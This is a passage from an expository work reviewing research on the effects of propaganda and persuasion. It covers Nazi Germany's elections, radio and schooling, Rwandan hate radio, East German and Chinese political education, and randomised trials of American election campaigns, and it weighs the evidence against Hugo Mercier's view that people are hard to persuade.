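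If most members did give up, they behaved much as Mercier would expect when a belief fails a test that anyone can see. Martin is an exception. Kelly says she recanted, but she went on delivering messages from space for decades under the name Sister Thedra.

The Unification Church's first American converts expected God to restore the world to the condition of Eden by 1967, and told recruits that those who joined early would get the best positions. The prophecy failed, but the church grew much faster in the 1970s than before. Most of the people who joined then had never made commitments based on the prophecy, so the growth is weak evidence about whether the early converts kept their faith.

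## The Nazi rise to power and the effect of radio

The Unification Church asked its members for their whole lives, and only a few thousand people in the West ever agreed. A political party can grow much faster because most of its supporters do nothing more than vote for it. The Nazi Party was a fringe group in 1928 and the largest party in Germany four years later. Its results in elections to the Reichstag, the national parliament, were:

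| Election | Nazi share of the vote | Turnout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 1928 | 2.6% | 75.6% |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | 82.0% |
| July 1932 | 37.3% | 84.1% |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | 80.6% |
| March 1933 | 43.9% | 88.7% |

The Nazis never won a majority in a free election. President Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933 because conservative politicians thought they could use Hitler's popularity and control him. The party had lost two million votes in an election less than three months earlier. By the next election, that March, Hitler's government had suspended civil liberties and arrested thousands of Communists, so the Nazi vote then partly reflects the government's power.

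Until then the Nazis took votes mostly from parties with weakly attached supporters. Between 1928 and July 1932, the two main liberal parties fell from 13.6% of the vote to 2.2%, and the main conservative party from 14.2% to 5.9%. The Social Democrats and Communists together fell only from 40.4% to 35.9%, and the Catholic parties kept their 15%. These totals hide some movement in both directions, but Germans whose church or labour movement had its own party, newspapers and social life seem to have been much harder to win over.

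A third of voters chose the Nazis, hundreds of thousands of people joined the party, and nearly everyone obeyed it after 1933. Each of these facts needs its own explanation, and how many people came to believe what the party told them is a separate question. Propaganda could have mattered a great deal for one of these and very little for another.

### Hitler's speeches

German officials took Hitler's oratory seriously enough to ban him from speaking in public. Bavaria did so in March 1925, and many other states followed. In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, Selb and Munzert (2018) counted 455 public appearances by Hitler between the end of the Bavarian ban in March 1927 and the election of March 1933. They estimated total attendance at 4.5 million or more, including repeat attendance.

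Hitler chose where to go, so simply comparing the places he visited with those he didn't would be misleading. He favoured populous areas, where the Nazis tended to do worse than in the countryside, and, after he began to campaign by aeroplane in April 1932, places near an airfield. Selb and Munzert used facts like these to estimate how likely each of 1,000 counties and cities was to get a visit before each election. They paired visited counties with unvisited ones that had been about as likely to get a visit, and compared how much the Nazi vote had changed in each since the previous election. They left counties next to a visited one out of the comparison group, since people there might have travelled to the rally.

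Suppose the Nazi vote rose from 2% to 15% of eligible voters in the visited counties, and from 3% to 15.5% in the unvisited ones. The increases are 13 and 12.5 points, so the estimated effect of a visit is half a point. Comparing changes removes the influence of any lasting difference between the two groups, but it can still mislead if Nazi support was already growing faster or slower in the visited counties. Selb and Munzert checked this for the three Reichstag elections from July 1932 onwards and found similar trends in both groups before the visits.

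Most of the estimated effects of Hitler's speeches were within one percentage point of zero, and hardly any were statistically distinguishable from zero. Neither repeated visits nor larger crowds made a noticeable difference. The Nazi vote doubled between 1930 and July 1932, but it grew less where Hitler had spoken.

The exception was the second round of the presidential election in April 1932. Hindenburg limited the campaign to six days and took no part in it, while Hitler flew to 21 rallies. According to IFLScience, the speeches gained Hitler one to two percentage points where he gave them, and he lost the election by 16. The effect is uncertain because the rallies affected only 32 counties and there was no earlier election to check the trends against.

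The study rules out that Hitler's visits swung whole towns, but he may still have persuaded some of the people who heard him. The average crowd was about 15,000. Suppose such a crowd came from a county with 100,000 voters, two-thirds of the crowd were already Nazi supporters, and Hitler won over a tenth of the other 5,000. Persuading a tenth of one's opponents in an evening would be impressive, yet the county's Nazi vote would rise by only half a point, which the study could easily miss. The study also could not detect any influence Hitler had on the whole country at once, because it would raise the vote in visited and unvisited counties alike. Selb and Munzert think this influence was limited, since few people read the Nazis' national newspaper and the party had little access to other media. They also point out that the speeches may have raised money or brought in members.

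Even a clear gain for the Nazis would not necessarily have come from persuasion. In the 1930 election, a visit from Hitler lowered turnout by 2.4 percentage points. This apparently reduced the Communist vote without adding to the Nazi vote. Selb and Munzert connect this with violence by the storm troopers, the party's paramilitary force, who attacked opponents around Nazi events. Some of those opponents may have been too afraid to vote.

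### Recruiting through clubs

Between Hitler's visits, local members, who numbered 850,000 by January 1933, did most of the party's campaigning. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) found that the party recruited faster where people had more social ties, although many writers had supposed that it appealed above all to isolated people whom modern life had cut off from their communities. The study used old city directories to count 22,127 clubs in 229 towns in the 1920s, including choirs, gymnastics clubs and societies of animal breeders, and matched them with a random sample of Nazi membership cards. In the half of the towns with more clubs per head, about 35 in every 1,000 residents joined the party between 1925 and January 1933, compared with 28 in the other half.

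Some other feature of a town could have affected both its number of clubs and its Nazi recruitment. Catholics and industrial workers, for instance, were less likely to join either a club of this kind or the party, so Satyanath and colleagues adjusted for their numbers and for the size of each town. They also looked at clubs from the 1860s, which were founded too early for the Nazis to have influenced them. Towns that had many clubs then still tended to have many in the 1920s. Many of the early clubs had grown out of the democratic revolution of 1848, so they are unlikely to mark places with long-standing support for dictatorship. The part of the difference in club density that dated back to the 1860s also predicted how fast people joined the Nazis. This makes it more likely that the clubs themselves helped the party, unless whatever made a town sociable in the 1860s, such as a large middle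 class, attracted people to the Nazis in some other way.

The clubs probably helped by putting Nazis in touch with people who already trusted them. Each party member brought in more recruits in towns with many clubs. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, had belonged to gymnastics clubs since 1904. He joined the party in 1929 and recruited many of his fellow club members. Another man had thought of the Nazis as criminals until he learned that a calm, quiet colleague he admired was one of their local leaders. Satyanath and colleagues also cite Helmut Anheier's research on party members in places without a branch. Those with at least four ties to clubs and similar groups were 18 times as likely to found a branch as those with none.

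The Nazis recruited much as the Mormons did, through friends and acquaintances. But Satyanath and colleagues found no link between club density and Nazi recruitment in German states with more stable governments. A trusted friend could make the party look respectable, but people still needed some reason to want a new government.

### Radio before and after January 1933

Radio could reach more people at once than rallies or clubs could, and about a quarter of German households had one by early 1933. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) studied its influence on voters in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*. Households that bought a radio were richer and more urban than those that did not, so comparing them would mostly have shown differences of class. The economists instead used the location and power of the transmitters to predict how well each district could receive the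 broadcasts. Two districts might have similar incomes, religions and past votes, but only one might be near enough to a transmitter for good reception. If their votes diverged after political broadcasts began, radio is a likely cause.

Before 1933 the radio mostly supported the government and gave the Nazis hardly any airtime, and support for the Nazis grew more slowly where reception was good. Once Hitler was chancellor he controlled the radio, and in the five weeks before the March election support grew faster where reception was good. Part of this reversal may have come simply from the end of hostile coverage. The broadcasts may also have convinced some listeners that the Nazis were now in charge and that it was wise to join the winning side. On either explanation, broadcasts to strangers changed how people voted.

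Radio later helped the Nazis enrol new members. By then, joining the party could help someone keep a job or get a better one, so a rise in membership is weaker evidence of belief than it would have been a year earlier. For this reason, Satyanath and colleagues counted new members only up to January 1933.

Adena and colleagues found that antisemitic broadcasts made antisemitic acts, such as denouncing Jews, more common in places where hostility to Jews had a long history. The broadcasts made such acts less common where antisemitism had historically been weak, perhaps because they put people off. The study identified places with a history of antisemitism using evidence from before the Nazi period, including medieval massacres. Because it measured acts, the broadcasts may not have changed many opinions even where they increased denunciations. People who already hated their Jewish neighbours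 could have learned from the radio that the authorities would welcome denunciations.

### The slump, jobs and terror

The Depression is the most obvious alternative to propaganda as an explanation of the Nazi vote. The party was tiny in 1928, before the Depression began, and its vote in free elections peaked in July 1932, a few months after registered unemployment had passed six million. But the unemployed were not its main supporters. The political scientist Gary King and his colleagues found in 2008 that unemployed voters turned more to the Communists. The Nazis gained most among groups such as shopkeepers and small farmers, who still had work but had become much poorer.

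The slump led different people to different parties, so it does not by itself explain why so many chose the Nazis. In *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (2022), Sebastian Doerr and three other economists studied the failure of the Danatbank in July 1931. The bank's head was Jewish, and Nazi propaganda blamed the crisis on Jews. The Nazi vote rose more in cities that had depended on the bank, and it rose most where antisemitism had a long history. This suggests that the crisis and the propaganda reinforced each other, because people who lost money or credit wanted someone to blame and the Nazis blamed a group that many of them were already prejudiced against.

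Hitler's government then made opposition dangerous. In November 1933, 95% of the votes in a referendum backed its decision to leave the League of Nations. In the concentration camp at Dachau, 2,154 of the 2,242 eligible prisoners reportedly voted for the government. Hardly anyone would call that persuasion, and it shows why the national result is poor evidence of what Germans thought.

Besides using terror, the government gained support from the economic recovery. Unemployment fell below a million by 1937, and many Germans gave Hitler the credit. In *Highway to Hitler* (2014), Voigtländer and Voth compared the votes of November 1933 and August 1934 and found that opposition shrank faster where the government had started building motorways. The roads employed too few people for the jobs alone to have won many votes. Voigtländer and Voth think people supported the government because they could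 see it getting things done. The Chinese Communists later won over soldiers such as He Rui in a similar way, by giving them good meals.

### Where Nazi propaganda failed

The British historian Ian Kershaw studied how far Germans believed Nazi propaganda. He complained that studies of the propaganda usually assumed it had succeeded. His evidence came largely from secret reports on public opinion, some written by the regime's police and officials and others by agents of the exiled Social Democrats. Both sides had reasons to distort their reports, but the reasons differed, so the reports are most convincing when they agree.

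In *How Effective Was Nazi Propaganda?* (1983), Kershaw argued that the propaganda worked best when it built on what people already thought and worst when it contradicted their experience or a strong loyalty. Factory workers who had to work longer hours were largely unimpressed by talk of a classless national community. Years of antisemitic propaganda did not stop Bavarian farmers from selling cattle to Jewish dealers, who often paid them more. When the Bavarian government ordered schools to remove crucifixes from classrooms in 1941, Catholic parents protested until it gave way. That summer, amid public unease and a bishop's open condemnation, Hitler halted the main programme for killing disabled people, though the killing continued by less visible means. The regime also failed to make people enthusiastic about going to war in 1939.

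Nazi propaganda's greatest success was Hitler's reputation. In *The "Hitler Myth"* (1987), Kershaw describes how Germans praised him for the economic recovery and for bloodless victories abroad, and blamed local party bosses for whatever they disliked. This view of Hitler was partly false, but people could point to evidence for it. It weakened when the evidence changed, especially after the defeat at Stalingrad early in 1943.

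These failures did not protect the people the Nazis persecuted. Kershaw found that many Bavarians disapproved of the violence against Jews in November 1938, often because of the damage to property, but that most of them cared too little about what happened to Jews to act. The regime needed ordinary people only to obey or look away, not to become fanatics. It needed a much smaller number to carry out its crimes, and the antisemitic broadcasts seem to have had the most influence on people who were willing to take part.

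### Radio and the genocide in Rwanda

Hundreds of thousands of ordinary people took part in the Rwandan genocide. Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militiamen and civilians from the Hutu majority killed at least half a million people, most from the Tutsi minority. Hutu extremists had set up a radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), in 1993. Its presenters referred to Tutsi as cockroaches, urged listeners to kill them, and sometimes announced where particular people were hiding.

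The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated the station's effect in *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014). RTLM broadcast on FM, whose signals travel in nearly straight lines, and Rwanda is extremely hilly. One village might receive the station clearly while a neighbouring village, equally far from the transmitter but behind a ridge, received nothing. Yanagizawa-Drott used a digital map of the terrain to calculate how much of each village could receive the signal, and compared this with the number of residents whom local courts later prosecuted for taking part in the genocide. Hills can also affect a village's farming or its access to roads, so he adjusted for its altitude, its slope and its distance from transmitters and towns. If these adjustments were sufficient, chance determined which of two otherwise similar villages could receive RTLM.

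More people took part in the killing where reception was better. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants, roughly a tenth of the total, to the station. He also found more militia violence in villages near those with good reception, even when their own reception was poor. He estimates that this spread between villages accounted for more of the militia violence caused by the station than its direct effect on listeners did. A few men who had heard the broadcasts could have joined a militia and recruited others in nearby villages.

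The political scientist Scott Straus had earlier argued that the station's importance was exaggerated. In *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), he pointed out that killing started early in some areas that RTLM did not reach, and that many of its most violent broadcasts aired after most of the victims were dead. Most of the approximately 200 convicted perpetrators he interviewed said they joined because local officials or other Hutu men came to their homes and demanded it, and few cited the radio as the reason. He concluded that the broadcasts had some effect at the margins, such as by emboldening hard-liners, but could not account for the genocide as a whole.

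Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree less than it first appears. If RTLM caused a tenth of the participation, most perpetrators would be right to say that the radio had not influenced them. A man whose neighbour dragged him along might also not know whether the neighbour had been listening to the station. But perpetrators had reason to tell an interviewer that others had forced them, because it made them look less guilty.

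Gordon Danning challenged the estimate more directly in 2018, in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* He argued that people who could receive the station did not necessarily listen to it, and that what is known about the station and its audience makes a large effect doubtful. If he is right, the estimate may reflect some other difference between villages with better and worse reception. The number of prosecutions is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on who survived to accuse the killers. The figure of 51,000 is therefore best treated as a careful estimate that assumes the terrain had no other important effect.

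Even if the figure is right, it does not measure how many people RTLM persuaded. Some listeners may have come to believe that their Tutsi neighbours were planning to kill them. Others already wanted to attack and learned where to go, or understood that the authorities would reward killers and punish men who refused. An experiment in Rwanda a decade later shows that radio can affect behaviour without changing much of what people privately believe. The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009) randomly assigned communities to listen to a radio drama about either reconciliation or health. After a year, those who had heard the reconciliation drama had different views of how their community expected people to behave, and they disagreed more openly and cooperated more, but their personal beliefs about prejudice and violence had hardly changed.

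### Mercier's interpretation

Mercier sees the Nazi case as support for his view that people are hard to persuade. According to Harkness, Mercier holds that neither Nazi propaganda nor Hitler's speeches persuaded most Germans. In his account, demagogues generally succeed either by taking up ideas that are already popular or by repression, in which case propaganda serves more to display their power than to persuade.

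Much of the evidence fits Mercier's view that people are cautious about whom they believe. Hitler's visits changed few votes, the Catholic and left-wing parties kept most of theirs, and antisemitic broadcasts worked best where antisemitism was already common. The role of the clubs fits too, because Mercier expects people to accept more from those they have reason to trust. But such caution gives little protection when the trusted person is a Nazi. The man who changed his mind about the party because of his admirable colleague was following a sensible rule and was still misled.

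His account is weaker if it implies that propaganda makes little difference when it takes up ideas that are already popular. A German could dislike Jews for decades without denouncing one, and a Rwandan farmer could resent Tutsi without killing anybody. A broadcast that gets such people to act has changed something important, even if their prejudices stay the same. Propaganda can also do harm with a low success rate. The Nazis came to power without persuading most voters, and 51,000 people are enough to kill a great many others.

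Before 1933, the Nazi party grew more slowly where Germans could hear the government's radio news, and this is the hardest evidence for Mercier to explain. The government could not punish anyone for voting Nazi, so its broadcasts did not work by frightening listeners. They also went against the trend, since the Nazis' ideas were becoming more popular every year. Perhaps listeners trusted the radio and learned things from it that made the Nazis less attractive, which would fit Mercier's view of how individuals weigh information. But it would also mean that a trusted source had persuaded many people at once, which he thinks very rarely happens.

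## Schooling in Nazi Germany, East Germany and China

Germans could switch off Hitler's broadcasts, but their children had to go to school. Pupils arrive with few political opinions, stay for years and lose marks for wrong answers. The teacher who tells them about their country's enemies also taught them to read and has been right about nearly everything they could check. Mercier expects people to reject claims that clash with what they know or come from someone they distrust. A seven-year-old seldom has either reason to reject what a teacher says, and often only the child's parents could say anything different. *Incitement, genocide, genocidal terror, and the upstream role of indoctrination*, a 2018 paper on preventing genocide, adds that children are a captive audience for schoolbooks and that an authority controls the classroom.

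All this makes schools the most likely way to change a whole population's beliefs permanently, but it is hard to show that they have this effect. A government that rewrites its textbooks usually also takes over the newspapers and youth clubs, so a generation's new opinions could have come from any of these.

### Germans who grew up under the Nazis

The Nazis put race into the whole curriculum and made children join the Hitler Youth, whose official training handbook gave 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) uses national surveys from 1996 and 2006 to test whether this indoctrination lasted. Respondents answered seven questions about Jews on a scale from 1 to 7. Voigtländer and Voth kept about 5,300 people in 264 towns whose parents and grandparents were German. They counted people as committed antisemites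 if they chose one of the two most hostile answers to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, are partly responsible for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims.

About 4% of the sample met this definition, compared with about 10% of people born in the 1930s. After adjusting for education and other differences, Voigtländer and Voth found a gap of 5.8 percentage points between the 1930s cohort and everyone else. Part of this gap exists because Germans born later have tended to be less antisemitic. Compared only with other people born before 1950, the 1930s cohort was 3.9 points more likely to be committed antisemites.

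These people probably meant what they said. By 1996 a German had nothing to gain from telling an interviewer that Jews had brought persecution on themselves, and good reason to keep quiet. If we treat a Nazi childhood as a message and the other cohorts as a control group, the persuasion rate for committed antisemitism is about 6%. This rate counts only extreme opinions that lasted through half a century of official condemnation, which may be why it seems low for so much teaching.

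The effect was larger where antisemitism had a history, which Voigtländer and Voth measured by the vote share of openly antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1912. Where those parties had won nothing or had not stood, people born in the 1930s were still about 4 points more likely than others to be committed antisemites. Where the parties had averaged 10% of the vote, the estimates imply a gap of about 8 points. Antisemitic radio broadcasts seem to have backfired in places without such a history, whereas children there still moved in the direction the regime wanted.

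Whether the schools were responsible is less certain. Voigtländer and Voth found that the number of radios, cinema seats and party members per head in a town did not predict how much more antisemitic its 1930s cohort was. They infer that the main cause was schools and the Hitler Youth, which were much the same everywhere. Because of that uniformity, they could not separate the effects of the two.

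The ages also fit this explanation poorly. A child born in 1939 was six when the war ended and can have had almost no Nazi schooling, while many people born in the 1920s went through school entirely under the Nazis. Yet men born in the 1920s were no more likely than other Germans to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth argue that the most fanatical of these men had volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the military branch of the SS, and died in the war. They show that fewer men of that age survived in places with more antisemitic activity, and that women born in the 1920s were more likely to be committed antisemites. To explain the youngest group, they cite research that finds prejudice in children even before school age. But children that young learn mostly from their families and neighbours, so some of the antisemitism found in the surveys probably came from what people heard at home.

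### East Germans and the state

East Germany lasted forty years, long enough for many people to go through school and most of a career there. In *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) found that after reunification East Germans wanted a larger role for the state than West Germans did. Using surveys from 1997 and 2002, they estimated that the two groups would agree in 20 to 40 years if their views kept converging at the same speed.

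East and West Germans' views have since converged more slowly. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023), in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, repeated the analysis with a further survey from 2017. In 1997, East Germans had been 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to hold the state mainly responsible for the financial security of the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people in need of care. The gap in views on support for the unemployed was on course to close by 2025. The gap on support for the sick was still 9.8 points in 2017 and had shrunk by only 1.5 points in fifteen years, so at that rate it would take another 98 years to close. On average, individuals' views stopped converging after 2002, and most of the later change came from younger people replacing older ones.

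According to NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary of the original research, lessons in the virtues of communism are one possible cause of the difference between East and West Germans. But East Germans had also lived with a state that gave them jobs, flats and nurseries, and many lost their jobs after 1990. When Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln allowed for regional unemployment, their estimate of the East–West difference in 1997 fell by a quarter to a third. Other economists have pointed out that the two halves of Germany differed before the division, and that many people who disliked communism left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961.

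The pattern by age suggests that school was not the main cause. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found the largest differences among older people, who had lived under communism for longest. Someone aged 65 in 1997 was already 17 when East Germany was founded, so her working life explains her views better than her lessons do. People born in the 1990s to East German parents also wanted more from the state than those with West German parents, wherever they now lived. They had never attended an East German school and probably learned this from their families.

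East Germans also rejected much of what their schools had taught. *The New State That We Are Building*, a 2021 paper, notes that the communist regimes and their symbols remained alien to most Eastern Europeans. In East Germany's only free parliamentary election, in March 1990, the renamed ruling party won 16% of the vote. East Germans had heard for forty years that the Party should lead and the state should provide. Most seem to have kept only the second belief, and they had also seen the state provide.

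### A new politics course in China

The Chinese government later changed what its schools taught without changing much else, which gave economists a better test. Between 2004 and 2010 it introduced new textbooks for senior high schools, a few provinces at a time. The education ministry wanted students to acquire "a correct worldview, a correct view on life, and a correct value system". Pupils who started senior high school in a province's first year of the new curriculum used the new books for all three years. Those who had started a year earlier kept the old ones, because each group's university entrance exam covered the books that group had used.

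Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, compared the old and new textbooks for the politics course. Mentions of "election" rose from 2 to 120, and mentions of "democracy" from 11 to 282. Students using the new books read about how citizens vote for village heads and local congresses, but also that political participation is orderly only under the leadership of the Communist Party. Mentions of the "market economy" fell from 208 to 67, and students were taught that markets left to themselves cause waste and widen the gap between rich and poor.

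In the spring of 2013 the economists emailed every undergraduate at Peking University, and 1,954 of them, or 18.6%, completed a survey. About a third had used the old books. Suppose a province switched in 2008. Cantoni and colleagues in effect compared its 2008 entrants with its 2007 entrants, and then subtracted the difference between the same two years in provinces that did not switch. Selb and Munzert compared changes in the Nazi vote in much the same way. In general form:

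attitude = province effect + year-group effect + β × (1 if the student used the new books, otherwise 0) + individual variation

Here β is the effect of the new books. Richer provinces tended to switch earlier, but this would distort β only if something else had also changed abruptly between one year group and the next. Attitudes had barely changed before the switch, and several jumped with the first students to use the new books.

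The table gives effects in standard deviations, with rough 95% ranges calculated from the study's standard errors. A positive figure means students moved in the direction the government wanted.

| Outcome | Effect | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in government officials | 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.42 |
| Belief that China is democratic | 0.21 | 0.07 to 0.36 |
| Scepticism about free markets | 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.36 |
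| Belief that officials are honest and public-spirited | 0.16 | 0.03 to 0.29 |
| Doubt about unrestricted democracy | 0.16 | −0.01 to 0.34 |
| Feeling Chinese more than a citizen of the world | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Inclusive view of ethnic minorities | 0.06 | −0.08 to 0.21 |
| Support for protecting the environment | −0.16 | −0.36 to 0.03 |
| Avoiding stocks and bonds | 0.21 | 0.06 to 0.35 |
| Political activity, such as voting | 0.08 | −0.10 to 0.26 |

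An effect of 0.25 would move a student from the middle of the group to above about 60% of it. That is at least twice the effect of the pastors' religious lessons in the Philippines. But the ranges may be somewhat too narrow. A stricter test, which allows for whatever students from the same province have in common, suggests that a difference in trust this large would appear about 6% of the time even if the books had no effect.

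The persuasion rates were often high. Cantoni and colleagues report a median rate of 8% across all the questions, and rates above 20% for more than a quarter of them. The rate for scepticism about markets was 24%. Without the new books, about 64% of students would have declined to say that a market economy is always the best system, and the books added 8.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the remaining 36%. The Party had also approved the old books, so these figures measure the effect of revising political education, and the effect of having it at all could be larger.

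### Whether the students meant it

The students had passed a demanding exam on this material, so they might have just repeated the right answers. Cantoni and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking for opinions, mostly in the words of existing social surveys. No exam had asked students how far they trusted the police, for example. The answers also varied a good deal, and 65% of students rated their local government's trustworthiness at 3 or less out of 5. Science students, for whom the politics exam mattered much less, showed similar effects, though the effect on their view of markets was no longer clear. Students' trust in banks, foreign investors and non-governmental organisations did not change, so they had not just become more agreeable.

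Students answered privately, at a university known for its liberal opinions, and the effect was no larger among those who were more cautious about risk. This makes it less likely that they had only learned from the books what it was acceptable to say. The new books also made them 5.5 percentage points less likely to have invested in stocks, which fits their greater doubts about markets.

Four in five students had ignored the emailed survey, so in 2014 the researchers sent a team round the dormitories with a paper version. Of 446 students who had not answered online, 347 completed it. The effects on trust in officials and views of markets were similar to those in the online survey, but the effects on doubts about unrestricted democracy and on political activity were quite different. The finding about unrestricted democracy is therefore the least secure of the positive results.

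The new textbooks persuaded students partly by informing them. Students who had used them were more likely to know that China holds elections for village heads and local congresses. Learning this gives a student a reason to think China is more democratic, especially if she isn't told how little the elections decide.

The government failed to change students' views on protecting the environment. The new books hardly mentioned the subject, and students may have seen environmental protection as a threat to economic growth. Students' views of minorities also barely changed, even though the term for the Chinese as one ethnic group went from one mention to 100. There was little room for improvement, since 85% could already imagine marrying someone from another group. Students also had their own experience to draw on, as 84% had worked with a minority student at school. Few can have known much at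 first hand about the honesty of provincial governments, so they had less evidence against what the books said about it.

### When schools provoke resistance

Cantoni and colleagues had thought students might turn against lessons they knew were political, and cited early work by the political economist Vasiliki Fouka, who had found such a reaction in the United States. After the First World War, several states barred German from their schools to make immigrants' children more American. In *Backlash* (2020), Fouka studied German-Americans in Ohio and Indiana who were of school age when the bans took effect. She compared them with older German-Americans in the same states, and with people of the same ages in neighbouring states that had no ban.

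The bans had the opposite of their intended effect. German-Americans who had gone to school under them were more likely to marry other German-Americans and give their children distinctly German names, and less likely to volunteer for the US forces in the Second World War. Fouka argues that parents who saw the school as a threat to their culture worked harder to pass it on at home.

In the 1970s the Indonesian government built about 61,000 primary schools, partly to strengthen national identity and weaken the influence of religion. In *Islam and the State* (2020), the economists Samuel Bazzi, Masyhur Hilmy and Benjamin Marx found that many younger children moved to the state schools. But more of them then wanted to continue their education, and Islamic secondary schools took them in. Islamic organisations also responded by opening schools in areas where the state had been building, and spent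 more time teaching religion in them. Overall, religious education increased, and the generation the government had meant to make more secular became more religious.

In both countries the government was attacking a loyalty that families already had and could teach their children in some other way. The Bavarian parents who made the Nazis put crucifixes back in classrooms were defending a similar loyalty, with the Catholic Church behind them. Few German families felt as strong a loyalty to Jews. Voigtländer and Voth quote a former member of the Hitler Youth who wrote that children like him "never had a chance" unless their parents were brave enough to pass on their opposition, and that few were. The new Chinese textbooks conflicted with no comparable loyalty among most students at Peking University, who only had to think somewhat better of officials they had never met.

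### Access to uncensored news

Chinese students could also have looked for other accounts on the internet. Yuyu Chen and David Yang, two of the economists who studied the textbooks, tested whether students would do so if it were easy. In an experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing, reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), they gave some students, chosen at random, 18 months of free access to a service that bypasses the government's internet censorship.

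Access alone changed very little. Nearly half of the students who were offered the service never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news. For a few months, Chen and Yang also sent some of the students quizzes about stories in the Chinese edition of the New York Times and paid them for correct answers. These students kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped. They came to know more about censored events, trust their government less and expect slower economic growth.

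So the students' schooling had not made them unable to accept a different account. Most had not thought foreign news worth their time, but many changed their views once they read it. The textbooks' effect therefore looks less permanent than it might in a survey of people who have read little else. But such changes of view would not spread easily. Students told their roommates some of what they had read, and Chen and Yang calculated that so little passed between people that censorship could survive even if many more could get around it.

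## Election campaigns and doorstep conversations

The Beijing students had used one party's textbooks for years and seldom looked for another view. American voters hear from two parties that contradict each other, and they can ignore both without losing marks or a job, so a campaign has to rely on persuasion. A campaign can also choose at random which voters to contact, which has allowed political scientists to run dozens of randomised trials.

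### The 1940 election

Before such trials existed, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld tried to observe a campaign's effects by interviewing the same voters repeatedly. He, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet followed 600 people in Erie County, Ohio, from May 1940 until November, when Franklin Roosevelt beat the Republican Wendell Willkie. In *The People's Choice* (1944) they reported that about half had picked a candidate by May and kept to him, and that only about 8% switched sides. The people who followed the campaign most closely had mostly decided already, and they paid more attention to their own side.

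Voters who decided late or changed their minds often gave a conversation as the reason. Lazarsfeld and his colleagues suggested that ideas travel in two steps, first from newspapers and radio to "opinion leaders" who follow politics closely, then from them to friends and relatives who don't. A workmate can choose a good moment and answer objections, and people have more reason to trust him than a broadcaster. But the researchers identified opinion leaders by asking people whether they had recently tried to convince anyone or given political advice. They did not trace who had influenced whom, and friends who vote alike may already have been alike when they met.

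The campaign may have had a strong effect even though few voters switched, because each party may have kept voters it would have lost if its opponent had campaigned and it had not.

### Forty-nine experiments

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, avoided this problem by using studies that compared voters a campaign had contacted with similar voters it had not. The groups were mostly chosen at random. The opposing campaign did not know who was in which group, so it could not aim its reply at one of them. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 earlier experiments with nine studies of their own.

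In general elections, where a Democrat usually faces a Republican, campaign contact in the two months before the vote had an average effect of about zero on which candidate people chose. Kalla and Broockman's best guess from the earlier experiments was that letters, calls, visits and advertisements persuade about one voter in 800. Their most optimistic estimate was one in 175.

Few earlier experiments had measured the effect of conversations precisely, so Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, a canvassing organisation linked to the trade unions. It first recruited voters by post for an online survey on many subjects. Canvassers then visited them, asked which issue mattered most to them, and explained the candidates' records on it. A randomly chosen comparison group had a conversation about something else. Later surveys, with no obvious connection to the visit, asked everyone about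 the candidates. Across all the studies of visits and calls close to a general election, old and new, the average gain was 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% range from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 1.7. The average is small, but the range includes effects that could decide a close race.

The canvassers could persuade voters in other elections. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, their visits raised support for their candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. Earlier experiments also found effects in primaries and referendums. Kalla and Broockman argue that this is because most voters want to know only a candidate's party, and in these contests they have no party label to rely on.

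Timing mattered too. In four studies of general elections, early contact worked at first but had little or no effect by the time people voted. The figures are approximate gains in percentage points:

| Contact | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured later | Late contact, measured soon after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letters in state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
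| Television advertisements for Rick Perry, governor of Texas | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Visits in Ohio's 2016 Senate race | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Visits in a 2015 state legislative race in Washington | 5.8 | 1.9 | – |

Only the effects in the first column are clearly different from zero. Kalla and Broockman think that early contact raises considerations voters haven't yet thought about, and that by autumn voters have already heard them from the news and the other side. Forgetting probably explains some of the decline as well, since the effect of Perry's advertisements disappeared within a week, many months before the general election, when there was much less campaigning to compete with them.

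A few campaigns did persuade people close to a general election. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find supporters of abortion rights, then wrote to tell them that the Republican senator supported those rights less than many of them thought. The letters persuaded about 4% of the recipients. Working America used its early experiments to find out which voters responded, and concentrated on them. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that this gained it an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race. The canvassers had not been able to guess beforehand which voters would respond. Kalla and Broockman warn that these results may be flukes, because with so many studies a few would show an effect by chance.

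The trials also measure only the effect of one more contact, because both groups in each trial lived through the same campaign and knew the same candidates. If a party had stopped campaigning altogether, or had chosen a different candidate, it might have lost far more votes than the trials suggest.

### Thirty seconds of advertising

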